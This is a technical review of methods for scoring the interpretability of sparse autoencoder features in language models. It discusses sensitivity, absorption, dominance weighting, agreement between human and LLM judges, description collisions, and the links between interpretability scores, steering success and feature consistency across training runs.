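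The main test used an SAE with about a million features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The researchers kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activating snippets and still activated on at least 90% of them after they were shortened. This left 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features, of which 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of 0.9 or more. Among these highly rated features, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

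Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable features having poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6% of the highly rated group. Some of the 82 may also have scored low by chance. With ten snippets, a feature whose true sensitivity is 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance probably doesn't explain the 23 worst cases. Eight highly rated features had a sensitivity of zero, but the generated snippets may have caused this for three of them. Those snippets began with the words meant to activate the feature, so the model had no context before them. The test also didn't cover the nearly 80% of features that the filters removed.

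Sensitivity and the automated score correlated at only 0.24. Some features had high sensitivity but a low automated score, and most of these looked interpretable on inspection. The researchers attribute the low scores to noise in the automated test.

To check the generated texts, annotators compared 102 snippets with known activating examples without knowing each snippet's source. There were 62 generated snippets that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real activating snippets, and 16 snippets written for some other feature. The annotators called 79% of the failed snippets indistinguishable from the known examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated, and they rated all 16 snippets for other features as unrelated or weakly related. The comparison is rough, because with only 24 real snippets the 83% has a standard error of about 8 points,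 but the failures clearly didn't happen because the texts were off topic.

Failing the check doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is defective, because it may respond to something narrower than people notice. Suppose a feature activates on "watermelon" only in sentences about eating. Its sensitivity is low if it is labeled as a feature for watermelons, but high if it is labeled as a feature for eating them. Sensitivity, like monosemanticity, therefore depends on how finely one divides concepts.

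### Wider dictionaries miss more

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven variants of smaller SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Sensitivity fell in Matryoshka SAEs too, even though they are designed to avoid problems that come with larger dictionaries. At a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with more active features per input tended to have higher sensitivity.

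Differences in how often features activate don't explain the Gemma Scope result, which remained after the researchers reweighted the features to match on frequency. The filters are a more serious concern. They removed 51% of features from the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% from the largest, so the averages cover a different share of each dictionary. However, the trend also appeared with other cut-offs for the shortened snippets.

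Some of the decline may come from larger dictionaries having features for finer concepts. For example, one feature may activate on letters in base64 strings and another on digits, so a generated string could easily activate the wrong one. Whatever the cause, a wider SAE can get a better interpretability score while its features become less complete, and a designer who reports only that score would see an improvement.

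### Absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin and others described in earlier work. It can arise when one concept includes another, as mathematics includes algebra. Tian and colleagues explain that the pressure for sparsity tends to keep the general feature off whenever the more specific one is active.

Suppose the model represents mathematics by a direction $u$ and algebra by a perpendicular direction $v$, both of length 1. A text about geometry has the activation vector $u$, and one about algebra has $u + v$. An SAE could represent the algebra text with one feature for each direction. But the algebra feature could also include the direction for mathematics:

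$$u + v = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The encoder can easily keep the mathematics feature off on algebra. If the feature responds to $u \cdot x - v \cdot x$, its activation is 1 on geometry and 0 on algebra. The reconstruction is just as exact as when the feature activates on both, and the sparsity term is smaller, as it is when an SAE merges concepts that always occur together. An SAE that minimises the usual loss will therefore learn this arrangement, even though the mathematics feature then misses algebra.

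If algebra makes up 30% of mathematical texts, the mathematics feature now has a precision of 100%, because it fires only on mathematics, and a coverage (or recall) of 70%. Monosemanticity concerns only precision, so the feature is still monosemantic, and poor coverage isn't evidence of a second meaning.

Detection would rarely reveal the gap. Given the description "mathematics", an ideal scorer identifies all the activating texts and makes a mistake only if an algebra text appears among the non-activating ones. If 2% of all texts are about mathematics, about 0.6% are about algebra, and 20 random non-activating texts would include an algebra text in about 11% of tests. A single mistake would lower balanced accuracy only to 97.5%.

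Zhang and Wang describe a related problem, which they call sharding, in which several features have similar directions but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only seven times. When the researchers added either direction to the model's activations after phrases such as "The committee's primary", the model's score for "aim" as the next word usually rose. The two features had similar effects in this test, although a score based on activating texts would treat them as separate. The researchers chose "aim" after an exploratory search, so the example shows that sharding can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

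### Do heavily used features score worse?

Some features account for far more of an SAE's activity than others. Zhang and Wang measure this by dominance, the share of the total activation on an input that comes from one feature. If three features are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. Averaged over inputs, it is

$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right]$$

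Their benchmark covers more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 sampled features. For each SAE they scored, they sorted the eligible features by average dominance, divided them into quarters, and drew 20 from each. They scored the sampled features with DAME, which tests whether a description predicts the order of three texts by activation strength. At 80 features per SAE, 28,000 features would cover only about 350 SAEs, so either many SAEs had fewer eligible features or this comparison left some SAEs out.

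The most dominant quarter of features had the exact order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The 2.3-point gap is small (Cohen's *d* ≈ −0.28) but too consistent across SAEs to be chance (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸). The dominant features scored lower in 65% of SAEs, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect if there were no real difference.

The gap varied between sparsity methods. The table includes P-anneal, which gradually changes its sparsity penalty during training. The last column gives the median L0 as a percentage of the dimensions in the model's activations.

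| Sparsity method | Most dominant quarter | Other features | Difference in points | L0 relative to dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% | −5.9 | 5% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% | −4.0 | 5% |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 70.2% | −3.2 | 21% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% | −1.1 | 33% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% | +1.1 | 53% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% | +1.7 | 127% |

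Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant deficit. Zhang and Wang suggest that these SAEs' settings left too many features active, which spreads activation so thinly that dominance means little. The Gated SAEs typically had more active features than the activations have dimensions, so they were hardly sparse. Zhang and Wang's explanation fits JumpReLU SAEs well, since all 15 had a significant deficit in synthetic tests with controlled sparsity, but it fits Gated SAEs less well, since only 3 of 15 did.

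The effect of dominance also varies with the base model. On GPT-2 Small, dominant features scored 2.7 points higher than the rest. Among public SAEs for larger models, dominant features scored lower than the rest in 75% of those for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42%, 50% and 42% of those for three sizes of Qwen3. The paper presents these results as extending the finding to larger models, but the Qwen3 figures are what one would expect if dominance made no difference.

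### How robust the gap is

Dominant features might score lower because they need longer descriptions. On a panel of 28 SAEs, the score gap was 4.5 points with a prompted limit of 15 words, 4.1 with a limit of 30, and 4.8 with a limit of 60. The explainer's descriptions often exceeded the limit, averaging 23 words when the limit was 15.

Firing frequency doesn't account for the gap either. When Zhang and Wang paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one that fired about equally often, the gap was 2.0 to 2.5 points, slightly larger than without matching in the same analysis. But the paired features could still differ in other ways, for example if more of the dominant ones respond to grammar or punctuation.

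When the researchers changed the language models, the gap kept the same direction but varied in size. They combined two explainers with two scorers on six SAEs, and the average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points. With the original pair of models it was 11.3 points, about five times the benchmark's average, so these SAEs weren't typical.

A yes-or-no score found almost no difference between dominant features and the rest on two SAEs with DAME gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points. Zhang and Wang conclude that such scores can miss the weakness of dominant features. However, the descriptions may correctly predict when these features fire but not how strongly, which would not make the features polysemantic. One dominant feature, described as detecting XML tags and attributes, scored 0 on DAME, while another, for commas that separate items in a list, scored 1. The XML feature doesn't obviously have more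 meanings. Zhang and Wang's synthetic tests with known concepts support their interpretation, but the gap on real SAEs probably reflects both polysemantic features and descriptions that fail to predict activation strength.

The comparison also leaves out rare features. To be eligible, a feature had to be active in at least 80 text sequences, or one in 20 of the usual sample of 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens. The study therefore compares the most heavily used features with others that are still fairly common, and would exclude many of the very specific features that SAEs are known for.

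### Weighting the average

An ordinary average gives every feature the same weight. Zhang and Wang propose weighting each score $s_i$ by the feature's average dominance:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i \bar\rho_i\, s_i}{\sum_i \bar\rho_i}$$

The two averages can differ because a few features supply most of the activation. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the features account for half of all activation, and 27% account for 90%.

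If the most dominant quarter of features carries 90% of the weight, weighting only lowers the benchmark's average score from 63.5% to 62.0%, because the dominant features average 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. But in one BatchTopK SAE for Pythia, the dominant features scored 50.5% and the rest about 70.1%. The same weighting lowers its average from about 65%, slightly above the benchmark's, to about 52%. The true gap between its dominant features and the rest is probably smaller, because this was the largest gap in the benchmark and the 50.5% comes from about 20 features.

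The right weights depend on how researchers use the SAE. A weighted average is more useful for examining which features are active on a given text, since researchers will mostly be looking at dominant ones. It doesn't help someone who is searching the dictionary for a rare concept. A feature can also be strongly active and have little effect on the model's output, although Zhang and Wang call dominant features the most computationally important.

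A weighted average is also noisier, because a few features can determine most of it. Zhang and Wang also report the score of each quarter separately, which avoids choosing a single set of weights and shows whether heavily used features differ from the rest.

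## Agreement between people, language models and rival scores

DAME showed a clear weakness in the dominant features of two SAEs, while a yes-or-no score showed almost none. If both scores are meant to measure monosemanticity, at least one measures it badly or measures something else. Psychologists look for such problems by checking convergent validity, which means that different measures of one property agree, and discriminant validity, which means that a measure agrees less with measures of other properties. An anxiety questionnaire should correlate with clinicians' ratings of anxiety and only weakly with reading speed. If it correlates equally with both, perhaps because slow readers leave questions blank, it isn't a good measure of anxiety.

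### How noise hides agreement

Two scores can disagree merely because they are noisy. Random errors increase the spread of each score without making the two scores vary together, so they pull the correlation towards zero. If the underlying properties have a correlation of $\rho$ and the scores have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, the expected correlation between the scores is

$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

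Unreliable measurements weaken the observed correlation between two scores, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.178 across draws. If human ratings of the same features had a reliability of 0.7, the two sets of scores would correlate at only √(0.178 × 0.7) ≈ 0.35, even if the underlying properties were perfectly related. A correlation of 0.30 would therefore be close to the highest value these measurements allow, but a researcher might take it to mean that detection has little to do with human judgement.

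Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the true correlation, here 0.30/0.35 ≈ 0.85, but it also magnifies the uncertainty. With 56 features, the 95% confidence interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.04 to 0.52, and the corrected interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5. The data are therefore consistent with anything from almost no relationship to a perfect one. Better measurement helps more than correction does. Averaging detection scores over five draws would raise their reliability to about 0.52 and the ceiling to 0.60.

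The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If both scores use the same unrepresentative texts, their errors go in the same direction, and the correlation can exceed the ceiling.

### People and models on the same test

Paulo and Belrose gave people and language models the same intruder test, which is to find the one text out of five that doesn't activate the feature. Their 2025 preprint, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*, covers 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves, with 10 to 20 questions per feature. They shuffled the features and activation ranges so that they wouldn't learn a feature's pattern by seeing many questions about it in a row.

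The human evaluators were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations, where guessing gives 20%. Their scores for the 56 features correlated at 0.84 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is close to the highest correlation that noise in the scores allows. If the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, the human scores have a reliability of roughly 0.85 with about 15 questions per feature, and the model's scores have a reliability of about 0.97 with 100 questions per feature. These reliabilities limit the correlation to about 0.91.

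Four large models agreed with one another slightly more (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human evaluators (0.77 to 0.84). Noise in the human scores could explain most of the difference, though the models might also share scoring tendencies that people lack.

The human evaluators mostly scored higher than Claude, so more features would pass an 80% threshold with human scores than with Claude's. The correlation does not reflect this difference. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely above chance, yet its scores correlated at 0.64 with the human scores. A model can therefore be somewhat useful for ranking features by interpretability even if it is nearly useless for deciding how many are interpretable.

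Paulo and Belrose also report a correlation of 0.87 between two people on 40 features, with only three to five questions per feature. Under the same assumption about the spread of true accuracies, chance alone would limit the correlation to about 0.6 if the two had answered different questions. They probably answered the same ones. If so, the correlation shows that they judged those texts alike, but not that new texts would give the same scores.

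These results support using a strong language model in place of people on the intruder test, but they don't show that the test measures monosemanticity. People and the model could agree perfectly on a score of 75% for a feature that responds equally to Socrates and to Los Angeles.

### A 97% match and a correlation of 0.74

*C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on a detection task. Three annotators each worked through 30 features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they read 15 activating texts, wrote a description, and used it to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. GPT-5-mini was the judge in the automated version. On average, its predictions matched an annotator's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores correlated at only 0.74 (0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the individual annotators).

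Both figures can be right because they describe different things. The match rate counts single predictions, while the correlation depends on whether the same features come out better or worse. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 mismatches among 450 predictions. Each mismatch means that one side was right and the other wrong, which changes the difference between their scores for that feature by one answer. If $D$ is this difference and both sets of scores have variance $V$, then

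$$r = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{2V}$$

Suppose the 12 mismatches fall on 12 different features, half of them in each direction. The variance of $D$ is then 12/30 = 0.4. If the features differ widely, with a standard deviation of 3 correct answers out of 15, the correlation is 1 − 0.4/18 ≈ 0.98. If they differ little, with a standard deviation of 0.9 answers, it is 1 − 0.4/1.62 ≈ 0.75. The same 12 mismatches lower the correlation much more when nearly all features score about the same. The features in this study probably did, since average scores for the two kinds of SAE were about 0.92.

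People and GPT-5-mini agreed more often than easy questions alone would explain. If GPT-5-mini was right 92% of the time on these features too, it made about 36 errors in 450 predictions. An annotator who differed from it on only 12 predictions must have made at least 24 of the same errors. Two evaluators with that accuracy whose errors were independent would have agreed only about 85% of the time. Most of the errors therefore had a cause that people and the model shared. The features may have fired in ways that no reader would expect, or the 15 activating texts may have misrepresented them.

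Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini is a suitable substitute for human evaluators. That is reasonable for an SAE's average score, which a few mismatches hardly change. The evidence is weaker for ranking features, because with 30 features the 95% confidence interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9.

*Llama Scope* (2024) is an early example of checking only part of a grading scale, since its researchers chose not to distinguish grades 2 to 5 by hand. The rubric allows one or two examples that break the pattern for a 4 and "quite a few" for a 3. GPT-4o's grades showed no significant difference between TopK and ordinary ReLU SAEs, but if they had, the difference could have come entirely from grades that no human had checked.

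### When experts' descriptions score worst

People can also write the descriptions and leave the scoring to a model. In a project for the research programme SPAR in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of descriptions for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability researchers investigated each feature by testing prompts and changing its activation. An AI agent investigated the features with similar tools. Delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, prompted a language model to describe each feature in one step from a set of activating texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both kinds of automated description and scored the descriptions from all three sources.

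The project's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score alone, while the other two are averages of three scores. The table compares all three on the same measures. The embedding score measures how similar a description's vector is to the vectors of activating texts.

| Source of descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
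|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts still came last, and they had the best average on only one feature. But on at least one feature, their low score must be mainly due to the scoring. Delphi described this feature as responding to the phrase "so far" and got 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that it responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and got 59%. Delphi's score implies that almost all the activating test texts contained "so far". The experts' description also covers those texts, so a competent scorer should have recognised them. The description could lose points on non-activating texts that contain "thus far" or "to date", but a random sample would contain few of these.

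The experts described another feature by its effect, saying that it anticipates a next word related to applications. Their description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. Detection penalises descriptions of effects, and would also penalise one for the Pythia feature that promotes feminine pronouns. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are easier to explain by their effects.

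The experts may also have made mistakes. One of their descriptions, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored only 30.5% on detection. Parkhamchuk and Payne say it held up in manual tests, and they consider the experts' descriptions better overall. But they judged the descriptions by their own criteria, such as covering edge cases and effects on the output, and report no independent test of whether the descriptions help people predict activations.

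They also suggest that the results are weak evidence of a ceiling set by feature quality. A ceiling could explain why the agent didn't beat Delphi, but not why the experts scored 27 points below Delphi on detection for the same features. The agent's behaviour suggests that the scoring is responsible instead. On one feature, it rephrased its description 45 times trying to get a 2% gain, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

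In a separate check of 50 Delphi descriptions, Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected 19. Seven covered the feature's activations too narrowly or too broadly, seven missed that the feature was mainly about output, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. Overall, the evidence is more informative about the score than about the experts. Researchers could settle the matter by giving people both sets of descriptions and comparing how well each set helps them make predictions.

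### Scores against one another

Paulo and Belrose computed five scores for their 56 features, so the methods can be compared directly. Their embedding score compares texts with other texts, without a description.

| | Intruder, model | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, people | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Intruder, model | | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Fuzzing | | | 0.71 | 0.46 |
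| Detection | | | | 0.58 |

Changing the task lowered agreement more than changing the evaluator did. People and Claude agreed at 0.84 on the intruder test, but human intruder scores and detection scores agreed at only 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.67. Noise could account for part of this gap. If detection had a reliability of 0.52 here, as it would with five draws on Pythia, the highest observable correlation would be about 0.66 and the corrected correlation about 0.75. The two scores would then be clearly related but not interchangeable. Among older scores, Zhang and Wang cite a correlation of 0.61 between simulation and a combination of detection and fuzzing.

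For image models, Filus and Pokuciński compared their Tversky score, which counts the other features that images share, with the MonoSemanticity score, which compares the images' vectors. They computed rank correlations across the features of 18 SAEs for each of three models. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP.

They attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to its vectors all pointing in roughly similar directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors are the same for every SAE trained on them, yet agreement between the scores also depends on how sparse the SAE is. Among the BatchTopK SAEs for CLIP, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.35 with about ten active features per image and 0.87 to 0.90 with about 64. With only ten active features, the overlap between two images may be too crude a measure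 of their similarity.

### Agreement that comes from a shared method

The high correlations for image models are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Filus and Pokuciński used the same base model to train the SAE and to supply the vectors for the MonoSemanticity score. An SAE rebuilds each vector from its active features, so images that share many active features will tend to have similar vectors, whatever those features mean. The two scores would therefore agree to some extent even if neither measured monosemanticity.

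The Tversky score also had strong negative correlations, often around −0.9, with the variance of the vectors of the images that activate a feature. But for vectors of length 1, the variance within a group is essentially one minus the average similarity between its members, so this check largely repeats the comparison with the MonoSemanticity score.

A shared language model can have the same effect. Suppose two scores measure unrelated properties, but the same model does the scoring for both and handles long descriptions badly. If description length accounts for half of the variance in each score, the scores will correlate at 0.5. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that all scores that use a language model as judge, including DAME, share this weakness, and that a better judge would change their values together. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's experiment, the agent's and Delphi's scores correlated at 0.81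 across features. One model wrote and judged both sets of descriptions, so some of that agreement may reflect that model's style.

*SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that relies less on a judge. It is based on whether features with similar descriptions tend to be active together. This removes some of the shared method, but a language model still writes the descriptions.

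To tell whether scores agree because they measure the same property or because they share a method, researchers also need to measure other properties. One useful measure is how concentrated a feature's activation is on a single token. When Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped their features this way, Delphi's descriptions averaged 89.5% for the five most concentrated features and 76.2% for the five most diffuse. The groups are small, but Heap and colleagues also found that scores tend to fall as activation spreads over more tokens. People and models may therefore agree about features partly because single-word features are easy for both. Researchers could test this by checking how much of the correlation remains among features with similar concentration.

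Across 246 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found a correlation of −0.66 between an SAE's automated interpretability score and how well it preserves the language model's predictions. Among the smallest dictionaries, the correlation was −0.88. They see this as a trade-off between interpretability and reconstruction. But the SAEs had six levels of sparsity, and denser SAEs usually reconstruct better, so the interpretability score may largely track sparsity. Researchers could check this by comparing SAEs with the same L0.

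Causal editing shows a clearer failure of discriminant validity. It is supposed to test whether features isolate single attributes, but on the Gemma SAEs its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the preservation of predictions. At least in this sample, an SAE's editing score contained almost no information beyond how well the SAE reconstructs.

### One description for many features

Discriminant validity also applies to individual descriptions. A good description should predict its own feature better than it predicts others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) points out that scores such as detection don't test this. If two features have the same description and fire on the same test texts, they get the same score, however much they differ on other texts.

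McCann examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. A label shared by $c$ features leaves $\log_2 c$ bits of uncertainty about which one it refers to. If $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$ and $N$ is the total, the average uncertainty is

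$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

This came to 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven features, out of the 9.5 bits needed to identify one feature among 722.

The result is less serious than it sounds because over half of the repeated labels appear in more than one layer, and a language model may well represent plural nouns in many layers. A researcher who knows the layer has far fewer candidates to choose from. The 15 most common labels also all concern grammatical number or gender, so this sample probably contains more closely related features than a random one would. Repetition within a single location is more of a problem. Ten features at one location are labeled "she", and nine at one location are labeled "he".

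Collision isn't evidence of polysemanticity either, because each of the 101 features could respond only to plural nouns. But one of them may score high even though "plural nouns" leaves out what makes it different from the others. In their notes, the researchers say that some respond to plural nouns in algebra and others to plural nouns in scientific texts or in several languages. Testing on random non-activating texts would rarely reveal that "plural nouns" is too broad for these features.

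All the labels came from people, and the features that share them are mostly related. To test whether machine-written descriptions fit unrelated features equally well, *SAEExplainer* (2026) compared the similarity of descriptions with the similarity of feature directions for 2,000 features of Llama-3.1-8B. In its examples, descriptions from the public database Neuronpedia tended to be broad even for features with very different directions. Zhang and Wang did find that features with more similar directions tend to have more similar descriptions. The rank correlation between the two similarities was 0.42 over about 95,000 pairs of features from 136 SAEs.

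To test descriptions directly, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For a feature $f$ with description $E$, a researcher picks the $k$ features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each such neighbour $g$, the judge $J$ estimates how likely $f$ is to fire on a text $t^+$ that activates only $f$ and on a text $t^-$ that activates only $g$:

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\big)$$

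A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts per neighbour, the test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. McCann did not run it, so nobody knows how much it would change the ranking of features.

The same paper has an alternative that takes less compute, which is to divide a detection score by the number of features that share the description. This is much less convincing. It would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009 even if the description were correct, and changing the wording to "nouns in the plural" would restore the 0.95.

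## Whether higher scores predict steering success or features that recur

Interpretability scores can agree with one another and still be useless for anything else. Psychologists say an admissions test has predictive validity when its scores predict how students later do in their courses. Researchers have tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores give better control over a model's output, and whether higher-scoring features recur when someone retrains the SAE from a different random start.

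### Ninety SAEs and a steering test

To steer a model with a feature, researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. If $d_i$ is the direction, $m_i$ is the feature's maximum activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength, the new activation vector is

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) compared steering success with interpretability scores across 90 SAEs of about 16,000 features each. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained one SAE for every combination of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B), five sparsity methods (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) and six levels of L0, from about 50 to about 820.

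For interpretability, they averaged the *SAEBench* detection score over 100 features per SAE. They then steered with the same features, one at a time, while the model answered ten instructions. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept in the feature's description ($C$), stayed on the instruction's topic ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

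$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The steering score is zero if any grade is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer gets no credit if it lacks the concept. The researchers used five instructions to choose the best of six steering strengths and the other five to compute the score. Most steering failed, with average scores of 0.13, 0.17 and 0.14 out of 2 for the three models.

To compare the two rankings of SAEs, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair. If $n_+$ is the number of pairs in which the same SAE does better on both measures and $n_-$ the number in which each SAE wins on one, then, leaving ties aside,

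$$\tau = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Over the 4,005 pairs, tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Sparsity may explain some of this link, since sparser SAEs tended to get higher interpretability scores in this study and may also steer better. Among SAEs with about the same L0, the average tau was only 0.17 (interval −0.03 to 0.36). It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs but −0.22 and −0.05 for the two densest groups. The values for individual groups are imprecise because each group has only 15 SAEs and mixes three language models. A designer choosing between sparsity methods needs to compare SAEs at equal sparsity, where the interpretability score predicted little.

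Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to SAEs being trained for reconstruction and not for steering. They note that reconstruction is more closely related to interpretability (tau of −0.43 and −0.41 for two measures of reconstruction) than to steering (−0.24 and −0.20). But all four values are negative, so SAEs that reconstructed better tended to do worse on both. Differences in sparsity could explain this, as with the trade-off that Zhang and Wang reported.

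### Selecting features by their effect

Many features hardly affect the output, and Wang and colleagues suspected that these had diluted the comparison. They therefore selected features by how much each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. They gave the model the words "From my experience," and recorded the probability of the most likely next token, $p_{\max}$, with and without the feature amplified:

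$$\Delta C = \log p_{\max}^{\text{without}} - \log p_{\max}^{\text{with}}$$

If amplifying the feature raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5, $\Delta C$ is about −0.92. For each SAE, the researchers tried several sets of features with the most extreme values in either direction and kept the set that steered best.

Average steering scores rose to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.29, compared with 0.23, 0.29 and 0.26 for an earlier criterion, which favours features that make their associated tokens more likely. The new scores are about 30% higher on average. The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the earlier criterion, but that figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection.

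After selection, tau between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that interpretability is at best irrelevant, and may even be harmful, for the features that steer best. They compared the selected features' steering scores with the average interpretability of all 100 features, not with the selected features' own interpretability. A selected set could also be a single feature, and keeping the best of several small sets adds noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero. None of the negative correlations they found in subgroups was distinguishable from zero.

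Their test on individual features is more direct. When they steered with only the most interpretable tenth of the features, the average steering score fell by 35% for Gemma 2 2B and by 19% for Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10% for Qwen. Choosing features with high detection scores is evidently a poor way to find ones that steer well.

### When a feature fires and what it adds

This is a problem for anyone who uses interpretability scores to choose an SAE for steering, but it is much weaker evidence about monosemanticity. Steering depends on the direction that a feature adds, and detection scoring doesn't use that direction, as Chanin's shuffled-decoder control showed. A feature could fire on exactly one concept and add a direction that barely changes the next word. Conversely, the Pythia feature that promotes feminine pronouns has a clear effect, but its inputs are hard to describe.

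One of Wang and colleagues' examples fits this account. A feature for the symbol pi in mathematical expressions had a perfect interpretability score but a steering score of 0. When they amplified the feature, the model continued "I heard that" with a remark about people who live with their own thoughts. The feature may well be monosemantic despite its low steering score.

Other examples suggest a problem with the steering score, which depends on the judge finding the concept named in the description. A feature described as "terms related to differentiation" also scored 1 for interpretability and 0 for steering, yet the model's sample continuation was about "Math and Science". The feature seems to have pushed the model towards mathematics, but not towards differentiation specifically. Another feature, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", scored 0.57 on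 detection, which is lower than always giving the same answer can score. It scored 1.32 on steering, perhaps because almost any sentence fits the description. Vague descriptions can thus lower the detection score and raise the steering score, which would hide a positive relationship between them. Wrong descriptions would create a positive relationship by lowering both scores. Researchers could avoid both effects by having the judge compare the steered text with the feature's activating texts instead of its description.

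Successful steering is not evidence that a feature has a single meaning either. A direction halfway between those for Socrates and Los Angeles could make the model write about both, and a judge looking for Socrates would still rate the steering as successful.

### How many features turn up again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature of one SAE with one feature of the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

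Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

Paulo and Belrose also scored the features of two of the Pythia SAEs, using a detection test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature. The average score was 0.72. Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a considerable share of those found in only one run also scored well. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, an unrelated description and a score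 of 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical. It does show that a high score doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature.

### PW-MCC and the similarity of descriptions

A threshold of 0.7 divides features into shared and unshared. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes an average, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It is calculated like GT-MCC, the average similarity of matched directions in synthetic models, but with a second trained dictionary in place of the true directions. The true directions therefore don't have to be known, but the dictionary must be trained a second time. Because PW-MCC is an average, a value of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a partner with a similarity of 0.80, or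 that 70% have perfect partners and the other 30% have partners with a similarity of 0.33.

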